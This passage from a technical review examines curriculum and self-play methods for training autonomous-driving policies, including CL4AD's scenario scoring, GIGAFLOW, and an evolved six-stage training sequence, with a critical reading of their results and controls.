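CL4AD reuses the replay formula from the game experiments, which combines the rank of a scenario's score with its staleness, the time since it was last sampled. The share given to staleness, ρ, is 0.1 or 0.3, close to its value in the games. The setting β is 2 or 4 instead of 0.1, and a higher β weakens the preference for high scores. With 1,000 scenarios, the top-ranked tenth receives about 18% of the score-based draws at β = 4 and about 30% at β = 2, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

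Scoring and selection add only about 1% to training time. Every method draws on the same training scenarios, so only their proportion and order differ.

### Three kinds of score

Koprulu and colleagues compared seven scores. Three of them estimate regret from the value function's predictions:

- Average error measures how far the prediction was wrong in either direction. It is the score from the original replay method.
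- Positive value loss counts only the errors where events turned out better than predicted.
- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the best return a car has ever achieved in the scenario and subtracts the predicted return.

Average error favours scenarios with many crashes, whether or not the policy is learning from them. An episode continues after a crash, so a car can collect several penalties, and each unexpected one raises the score. Positive value loss ignores outcomes worse than predicted, but it relies on predictions that are poor early in training. Both scores worked better with 10,000 scenarios than with 1,000, probably because more varied experience improved the predictions.

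Maximum Monte Carlo was the most reliable of the three scores. This is surprising, because Rutherford and colleagues found that it did not correlate with learnability in robot navigation. They suspected that their robots, which saw only laser distance readings, could not predict returns well. Cars in GPUDrive observe the exact positions of others within 50 metres, so their predictions may be better. Koprulu and colleagues attribute the score's reliability to its independence from the value function, but it is only partly independent, since it subtracts the return that the value function predicts.

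Two more scores use the success rate. Ordinary learnability is p(1 − p), where p is now the share of cars in a scenario that reach their goals. The strict version counts only cars that arrive without colliding or leaving the road. The two scores can differ widely, as these invented results for ten cars show.

| What happens to the ten cars | Ordinary p | Ordinary score | Strict p | Strict score |
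|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive, five after a collision | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nine arrive, three after a collision | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Five arrive, none after a collision | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By the ordinary score, the policy has nothing left to learn from the scenario in the top row, even though half the cars crashed. Still, training with the strict score was among the slowest to reach a high success rate.

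Both versions measure variation between cars, whereas the original argument for learnability concerns variation between repeated attempts. If five cars always succeed and the other five always fail, the score reaches its maximum even though no car's result varies.

The last two scores measure how far the policy's driving departs from the recording, in the cars' positions or in their steering and acceleration. They are meant to measure realism, but early in training they also indicate difficulty, because a policy that cannot yet handle a scenario tends to drive very differently from the human driver in the recording.

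### Results at three scales

The table shows how much sooner the best curricula reached 99% success on unseen scenarios than uniform sampling did. The last column assumes draws are spread evenly.

| Training scenarios | Test scenarios | Runs per method | Saving over uniform sampling | Best-performing scores | Draws per scenario in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 3 | 77% of training time | Most of the seven | 800 |
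| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | Over 55% of steps | Maximum Monte Carlo, difference in actions | 80 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 72% of steps | Ordinary learnability | 10 |

At the smallest scale, the curriculum reached 99% in a billion fewer steps than uniform sampling. If training time is proportional to steps, uniform sampling needed about 1.3 billion steps (39 hours) and the curriculum about 0.3 billion (9 hours). In a separate test that ran 100 scenarios at once on a graphics processor with much less memory, the curriculum reached the same target 67% faster.

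These savings are probably somewhat overstated. At the smallest scale, Koprulu and colleagues tried four combinations of ρ and β for each score and kept the one that succeeded fastest on test scenarios, whereas uniform sampling has no settings to tune. The largest experiment reused the chosen settings, so this objection applies less to its 72% saving, but that figure comes from only two runs per method.

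They also compared CL4AD with four fixed rules, which rank the scenarios only once. One rule favours dense traffic, one sparse traffic, one fast traffic and one scenes where the cars are far apart. These comparisons show whether a curriculum has to adapt to the policy or only favour the right kind of scenario.

With 1,000 scenarios, CL4AD reached a 99% success rate 40% sooner than the sparse rule and 66% sooner than the dense one. If these time savings are measured the same way as the 77% saving over uniform sampling, the sparse rule needed about 38% of uniform sampling's time. A fixed preference for quiet scenes, with no adaptation, would then account for most of the gain.

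With 80,000 scenarios, the dense rule matched CL4AD and the other three gave no advantage. The best argument for an adaptive method is that an experimenter could not have known in advance which rule to use. But the result also suggests that adaptation matters less at this scale. Each scenario comes up about ten times during the run, so on average its score comes from a policy several hundred updates old. A ranking that old cannot follow the current policy closely, yet training with it still took 72% fewer steps.

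### Sooner, but not clearly better

By the end of training, the curriculum's advantage in success rate had almost disappeared. With 1,000 training scenarios and maximum Monte Carlo scoring, the policy succeeded in more than 99% of test scenarios, with collision and off-road rates close to zero. Uniform sampling also passed 99%, so the curriculum's lead was at most one percentage point. Cornelisse and colleagues' results with uniform sampling on a separate test leave even less room for improvement.

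The test is also easier than it sounds, because the Waymo test recordings contain only about one second of driving. Waymo withholds the rest for a prediction contest. GPUDrive places each car's goal at its last recorded position, so a car in the test has little time to crash before reaching its goal. Cornelisse and colleagues used Waymo's validation recordings, which last nine seconds. CL4AD's advantage in speed also appeared on the full-length training scenarios, so the nearby goals cannot explain it, but they make a final crash rate near zero less impressive.

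A separate evaluation suggests that the curriculum may have made one aspect of driving worse. It used a Waymo benchmark that scores, from 0 to 1, how closely simulated driving resembles recorded driving. The table compares final policies trained on 1,000 scenarios, and the last column gives the range across the seven scores.

| Measure | Recorded driving | Uniform sampling | CL4AD |
|---|---|---|---|
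| Overall realism, policy drives all cars | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Off-road component, policy drives all cars | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Overall realism, policy drives one car | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Off-road component, policy drives one car | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.42–0.65 |

Koprulu and colleagues attribute the gap to uniform sampling staying closer to the distribution of the recordings. But people seldom drive off the road, so a low off-road score probably means that the CL4AD policies left the road more often. This is hard to reconcile with an off-road rate close to zero. The short test goals may explain part of the discrepancy, since a policy could manage one second of driving but not eight.

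Choosing scenarios by their realism scores did not make driving more realistic either. The scores affect only which scenarios the policy trains on. The reward depends only on whether the policy reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road, so a policy is not penalised for cutting a corner to arrive sooner. Making the driving more realistic would require a reward that includes realism.

### Traffic that changes with the policy

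Each update changes all the cars at once, so a scenario that the policy had almost mastered can become difficult again. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and one gets through easily because the other hesitates. If an update stops the second car from hesitating, both cars arrive together and have to work out which goes first. Koprulu and colleagues found that this effect is strongest in dense traffic, where each car affects many others.

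Stored scores therefore go out of date, and rankings based on success changed fastest. At the longest interval measured, the correlation between old and new rankings of the top 100 scenarios was only 0.1 to 0.25 for most success-based scores, compared with 0.4 to 0.55 for maximum Monte Carlo and the distance from recorded positions. CL4AD needs a weaker preference for top-ranked scenarios than the game experiments used, because concentrating on the first few is risky when the ranking is unreliable.

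The scores also select for different amounts of traffic. Regret estimates increasingly selected dense scenes, where cars keep creating new problems for one another. Success scores shifted towards sparse scenes, partly because of how learnability is calculated. One failure among two cars gives a success rate (p) of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25, about five times the learnability of 0.0475 that results from one failure among twenty cars (p = 0.95). For reasons the results don't explain, ordinary learnability and the dense rule worked equally well with 80,000 scenarios, even though learnability had shifted towards sparse traffic in the smallest experiment.

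*TerraZero* (2026), which presents another self-play simulator, describes self-play as an automatic curriculum because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. In games such as Go, this makes the task harder, since a better opponent is harder to beat. In driving, a collision is bad for both cars, so a more competent driver is easier to avoid. Traffic is most erratic at the start of training, when no car can drive, and grows more orderly from there. Coordination may become harder, but the danger from other drivers falls, whereas a rising-risk schedule would increase it.

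A policy trained this way can do very well in ordinary scenarios and still fail in unfamiliar ones. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenarios in which their policy reached every goal and moved the goals behind the cars. Success fell to 53.5%, and 10% of cars collided. Fewer than 2% of cars in the training recordings reverse or make a U-turn. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenarios, the policy again reached every goal, but they did not test it on new scenarios of this kind to see whether it had learned a general skill.

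### GIGAFLOW

GIGAFLOW uses self-play with far more simulation than CL4AD and no curriculum over scenarios. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple used GIGAFLOW to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. That is about 9,500 years of driving, compared with about six years in a full CL4AD run. The training took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and would cost under $8,000 at public cloud prices. CL4AD saved a billion steps, or about 30 hours on its hardware, whereas GIGAFLOW runs a billion steps in 14 minutes.

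Its training used no recorded traffic or scripted scenarios. Up to 150 road users start at random places on variants of eight artificial maps and drive to random destinations. The simulator also randomises:

- the size of each road user, from about that of a pedestrian to that of a large van;
- how quickly it can accelerate and turn;
- how much it cares about collisions, comfort, red lights and staying in lane;
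- how long traffic lights last, and whether they work at all.

Drivers in GIGAFLOW have different preferences, so some are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy can't observe another driver's preferences, so it has to be ready for any of them. GIGAFLOW also adds danger deliberately. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply without warning. This keeps some erratic drivers on the road even after the policy has learned to drive well. The paper describes no gradual increase in their number.

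Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. The table compares its scores, out of 100, with the best earlier results they list.

| Benchmark | Traffic in the test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three tests | Rule-based cars and scripted hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Real scenes with reactive cars | 93.8 | 92.2 |
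| Waymax | Waymo scenes with reactive cars | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The combined Waymax score is CL4AD's own metric, but the policy also had lower collision and off-road rates than the other learned policies. It collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. According to the paper's own analysis, it could have avoided only five of these collisions. In most of the others, another car drove into it or the scenario began with a collision.

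The CARLA result is the most relevant to unfamiliar danger, because the benchmark's hazards are based on a catalogue of situations that lead to real crashes. The policy handled most of them without having trained on the benchmark's scripted scenarios. Pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road caused 20% of its remaining infractions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call these infractions a limitation of the benchmark, since avoiding them would require specialising in that kind of scenario. Some may also involve dangers that the policy did not learn to anticipate from random traffic.

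GIGAFLOW, however, trains on only some of its experience. It compares each action's result with the value function's prediction and discards the step if the difference is less than 1% of a running average of the largest differences. This removes about 80% of steps and makes training 2.3 times as fast. The method resembles Liu and Feng's idea of ignoring calm samples, but it selects samples by prediction error instead of danger.

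In a shorter experiment that used about 30% of the full computing budget, the version without this filter levelled off at a noticeably lower score on one of the CARLA tests. Prioritising experience may therefore improve the final policy as well as speed up training. But the filter selects single moments after the simulator has produced them, while CL4AD chooses whole scenarios in advance. Filtering makes sense when simulation takes less computation than learning, and choosing scenarios in advance makes sense when both take a lot.

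A smaller attempt to follow the same approach had much weaker results. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. One policy had 630 years of driving experience and the other had 57. They scored between 17 and 30 on the three CARLA tests, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW.

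The policy with 57 years of experience had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GIGAFLOW. Its low scores came mainly from breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. It sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Many of the other violations came from differences between the training rules and CARLA's.

Sisask and colleagues also found that randomness in the car's controls was essential. During training, each car's steering and acceleration were up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy's commands, and the policy could not observe the difference. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

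## Letting training sequences compete: is a steady rise in risk the best order?

CL4AD and most of the other methods choose scenarios by a score meant to predict their usefulness for training, such as learnability, estimated regret or the chance of a crash. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no such score. They trained policies on competing mixtures of scenarios and kept the mixtures that produced the best-driving policies. The sequence that emerged did not rise steadily in difficulty or risk. They then compared it with a three-stage curriculum from easy to hard, with CAT and with a replay baseline.

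### How the search works

Each candidate in the search consists of a policy and a list of target values for its training scenarios. The values describe the road, the density and speed of traffic, the physics of the cars, and the behaviour of other drivers, including time to collision and headway (the seconds between one car passing a point and the next car passing it). One round works as follows:

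1. For each of ten candidates, a program assembles a set of scenarios whose average features match the target values.
2. Each candidate's policy trains on its own set for 25,000 steps.
3. Each policy drives through 50 Waymo and 50 nuScenes scenarios kept out of training, and receives a score.
4. Most of the parents of the next round are top scorers, and about one in four is a random choice.
5. The next ten candidates are four copies of parents, three that combine the target values of two parents, and three with random changes. Each one inherits a parent's trained policy.

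The last step explains the title, since the biologist Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The search ran for 12 rounds, so a surviving line of policies trained for 300,000 steps, and the whole search took 12 × 10 × 25,000 = 3 million steps.

The scenarios come from a pool of 400 Waymo recordings and two sets of variants made from them: 1,510 by TrafficGen, a program that generates new vehicle positions and paths, and 658 attacks by CAT. The score is

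F = 40 + 0.36 S_W − 0.15 C_W − 0.09 O_W + 0.24 S_N − 0.10 C_N − 0.06 O_N

where S, C and O are the percentages of successes, collisions and departures from the road, and W and N stand for Waymo and nuScenes. A flawless policy scores 100. If a policy passes one more of the 50 Waymo scenarios instead of crashing in it, its score rises by about one point, so a single scenario can decide which candidates survive.

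### The six stages

Repeating the search for every new policy would take a lot of computation, so Ye and colleagues turned the record of their search into a fixed sequence. They looked for rounds where the features of the best mixtures shifted, divided the 12 rounds into six stages at those points, and averaged the target values within each stage. The table describes each stage relative to the others.

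| Stage | Training steps | Traffic | Ye and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25,000 | Dense, with short headways | Basic driving |
| 2 | 25,000–75,000 | Smooth, with long headways | Smooth control |
| 3 | 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and changeable, with short headways | Traffic interaction |
| 4 | 150,000–250,000 | Sparse and slower, on roads with more edges | Road structure |
| 5 | 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with long headways and long times to collision | Safety margin |
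| 6 | 275,000–300,000 | Calm, with gentle acceleration and long headways | Policy stability |

The most demanding traffic comes in the second quarter of training, and traffic throughout the second half is sparse, slow or calm. SAGE and AlignADV do almost the reverse, making attacks most frequent towards the end. Despite its label, the "safety margin" stage gives the policy practice in traffic with generous margins rather than pushing it to its limits.

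Ye and colleagues describe this pattern as a rotation of challenges, in which the policy works on one kind of skill after another and keeps what it has learned.

### The comparison with an easy-to-hard curriculum

Ye and colleagues trained five policies from scratch with each method, using TD3 in MetaDrive. Each method had 300,000 steps and the same 400 source recordings. The tests used 100 Waymo and 83 nuScenes scenarios that were not used in training or in the search. All of them replayed traffic as recorded. The figures are percentages, except for the overall score.

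| Trained with | Overall score | Success, Waymo | Collision, Waymo | Off road, Waymo | Success, nuScenes | Collision, nuScenes | Off road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 78.62 ± 1.55 | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 1.1 | 2.8 ± 1.1 | 65.5 ± 4.6 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 2.0 |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | 79.77 ± 1.36 | 81.0 ± 2.9 | 15.2 ± 1.3 | 2.6 ± 2.3 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 22.9 ± 3.7 | 9.2 ± 4.0 |
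| CAT | 80.09 ± 1.87 | 81.6 ± 2.0 | 16.2 ± 1.9 | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 66.5 ± 3.9 | 20.0 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 2.6 |
| Evolved six-stage sequence | 82.71 ± 0.42 | 85.4 ± 2.3 | 13.2 ± 3.1 | 1.6 ± 0.9 | 69.2 ± 2.9 | 21.9 ± 4.9 | 5.3 ± 1.8 |

The easy-to-hard curriculum scored 1.15 points more than the replay baseline. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of either method and only 1.2 times its own standard error, so it could easily be chance. The curriculum did have three fewer collisions per hundred Waymo scenarios, a difference almost four times its standard error. This advantage did not carry over to nuScenes, where the curriculum's collision rate was slightly higher than the replay baseline's.

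The evolved sequence scored 4.1 points more than the replay baseline, 2.9 more than the curriculum and 2.6 more than CAT. Each lead is at least three times its standard error. Ye and colleagues describe the lead over replay as a 19% reduction in "performance loss", which is 100 minus the score.

Almost three quarters of that gain comes from a higher success rate, and only about a fifth from fewer collisions. On nuScenes, the evolved sequence had almost the same collision rate as the replay baseline, and its clearest improvement was in staying on the road. This fits the sequence's emphasis on road edges, which account for a third of training in stage 4. CAT had the fewest nuScenes collisions of the four methods.

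The sequence's results are probably less stable than Ye and colleagues conclude from its score, which varied by only 0.42 between runs. Its Waymo success rate varied by 2.3 points, which alone would shift the score by 0.8 points. The score can vary so little only if runs that did well on one dataset tended to do worse on the other, and with five runs this is probably a coincidence. If the spread were really 1.5, as for the other methods, the sequence's lead over CAT would still be 2.4 times its standard error.

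### Why a calm ending might help

Independent theory supports rotating challenges. In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) analysed a simple linear network that learns several tasks one after another and is then tested on all of them. They derived that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar and that the most typical task should come last.

A small example shows how the rules work. Suppose three tasks require the same responses but present them in different-looking situations, and let c_jk be the similarity between tasks j and k. When the network learns task k, it adds a correction of size

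β_k = 1 − Σ_{j<k} β_j × c_jk

and its final error on task i is (1 − Σ_k β_k × c_ik)². An untrained network has an error of 1 on each task. The table uses an invented similarity of 0.5 between neighbouring levels of severity and 0.25 between mild and severe.

| Order of learning | Error on mild | Error on moderate | Error on severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, moderate, severe | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.203 |
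| Severe, moderate, mild | 0 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.203 |
| Mild, severe, moderate | 0.063 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.066 |

Steadily raising the risk works no better overall than steadily lowering it. Training on the mild task, then the severe one, and finally the moderate one, which has the most in common with the others, cuts the total error by two thirds. The steady rise does best on the severe task, but only by 0.004.

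Li and Hiratani found that both rules also beat random order in image classification. Their theory assumes that the network finishes each task before starting the next, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. TD3 keeps learning from stored experience, so driving stages overlap far more. The store usually holds a million steps. If it carries over between stages, most of the experience in it during stage 6 comes from earlier stages.

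The evolved sequence loosely fits both rules. Headways alternate between short and long in the first three stages, and training ends in calm traffic, the most typical kind. But the calm ending may also reflect how Ye and colleagues score a policy. They test it in recorded traffic, which is mostly calm, and a policy is likely to be best at what it practised last. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports this pattern in language models trained on reasoning problems. Models did better on hard problems when trained from easy to hard and better on easy problems when trained from hard to easy, but neither order worked as well overall as a uniform mix.

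CAT's advantage in the tests by Zhang and colleagues was much larger under attack than in recorded traffic, so a test with generated attacks might rank the four methods differently.

### Selection, hindsight and the missing shuffle

The evolved sequence had an advantage because it was the only method that used information from nuScenes. Its search chose mixtures by a score, 40% of which came from results on 50 nuScenes scenarios. The final tests used other nuScenes scenarios, so memorisation cannot explain the results, but the tests do not measure performance on an unfamiliar dataset, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The search also optimised the same formula that ranks the methods in the final comparison.

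The comparison gives each policy 300,000 training steps but doesn't count the 3 million steps used in the search. If ten later policies reuse the sequence, the search adds 300,000 steps to each policy's share, doubling its total. Reuse requires the sequence to work outside the setting that produced it, and Ye and colleagues have not yet tried it with another learning algorithm or simulator.

The six stages come from one search with one random seed. Ye and colleagues drew the boundaries between stages afterwards and say that other divisions are possible. Stages 1, 5 and 6 are each based on a single round of ten candidates, so another search might produce a different rotation. However, the averaged sequence worked in five new training runs, so its success did not depend on one lucky policy.

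The search also kept whatever gave the best score after the next 25,000 steps, although the aim was the best policy at the end of training. Li and Hiratani give an example in which a good order lags behind the average at first and overtakes it only around the fourth task. Choosing each stage by its immediate score could have ruled out that order. It could also rule out a stage of severe danger that temporarily worsened ordinary driving but led to a better policy later.

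Most importantly, nobody trained a policy on the six stages in a different order. The evolved sequence uses a selected mix of recordings, TrafficGen variants and attacks, while the replay baseline uses only the recordings, so the evolved sequence's lead could come from the mix rather than the rotation.

*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) rearranged the six segments of the game's first level. A player reaches each segment only by getting through the ones before it, so the layout works as a kind of curriculum. Policies won 94.7% of games with the original layout, an average of 89.0% across ten random layouts, and 48.5% with the segments reversed. Most of the gap between the original and reversed layouts was due to the reversed one being unusually bad, so without the shuffled control, the original order would have seemed much more helpful than it was. Each policy was tested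 on the layout it trained on, so this is only an analogy for driving.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable control for policies that learn a series of tasks. It keeps the tasks and training settings fixed and changes only the order, using a reversed sequence and a scrambled one. Ye and colleagues have published the scenario sets for their six stages, so the same control would be easy to run. Five shuffled runs would take 1.5 million steps, half as many as the original search.

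### What the ablations add

Ye and colleagues removed two parts of the search in turn and ran each version once. The table compares the results with the best line of policies from the full search, which was also run once.

| Version of the search | Overall score | Success, Waymo | Success, nuScenes | Most training any policy had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 84.0 | 82% | 78% | 300,000 steps |
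| Random scenarios at every stage | 71.8 | 70% | 57% | 300,000 steps |
| Policy reset at every stage | 67.9 | 67% | 51% | 25,000 steps |

Choosing scenarios at random lowered the score by 12 points, so the choice of mixture evidently mattered. But the random version also scored almost 7 points below the average replay baseline, and it left the road in 11% of Waymo scenarios, compared with 2.8%. About 84% of the pool is generated variants, and training on a random selection of them may do more harm than good. Part of the 12-point gap may therefore be due to a poor pool, so the full search's 5.4-point lead over the replay baseline is a more cautious estimate of its value. With only one run per version, even that estimate could be far from accurate.

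Resetting the policy at every stage lowered performance by 16 points, which is unsurprising because no policy trained for more than 25,000 steps. Ye and colleagues describe the reset as a deliberately destructive check. It confirms that a policy needs to build on earlier training, but that would also be true under a rising schedule. Neither ablation changes the order of the mixtures.

### Replies open to a defender of rising risk

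Three coarse stages are a weak version of raising risk step by step. Nie and colleagues raise the intensity of SAGE's attacks continuously. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a method that moves from easy tasks to the target in many small steps, taking the next step only when the policy's return passes a threshold.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones to avoid other air traffic while raising the strength of a disturbance to their observations from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The resulting policy coped better with false satellite-positioning signals, which were not part of this training, than policies from other robust training methods did. However, the policy chosen for use came from strength 4 rather than 5. The comparison also does not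 isolate the effect of the gradual rise, because the other methods differ in more than the order of training.

Coarse stages cannot fully explain the curriculum's weak result, because the evolved sequence has only six stages and changes abruptly between them. A stronger explanation is that the easy-to-hard curriculum did not adapt to the policy. Ye and colleagues cite *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) for this baseline, but that method has no fixed stages. It gives most practice to tasks on which the policy is improving fastest, returns to tasks the policy may be forgetting, and ideally ends with a uniform mix. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, too, a fixed ranking brought no gain, but selection by predicted success did. However, this explanation supports adaptive curricula, not the claim that risk should rise on a preset schedule.

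A defender can also point out that the experiment involved little serious danger. The curriculum's stages followed difficulty, and a difficult scenario isn't necessarily dangerous. Ye and colleagues describe three mixtures from the first round of the search, and even the most intense had an average minimum time to collision of 6.9 seconds, compared with about 0.6 seconds for AlignADV's candidate attacks. The two studies may measure it differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the three mixtures were mostly mild.

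Finally, 300,000 steps is a short training run. Even AlignADV needed almost twice as many to reach its crash-rate target in normal traffic, so the benefits of a rising schedule may appear only with longer training. But in Wu and colleagues' image experiments, order mattered mainly when training was short, so a longer run could also reduce the evolved sequence's advantage.
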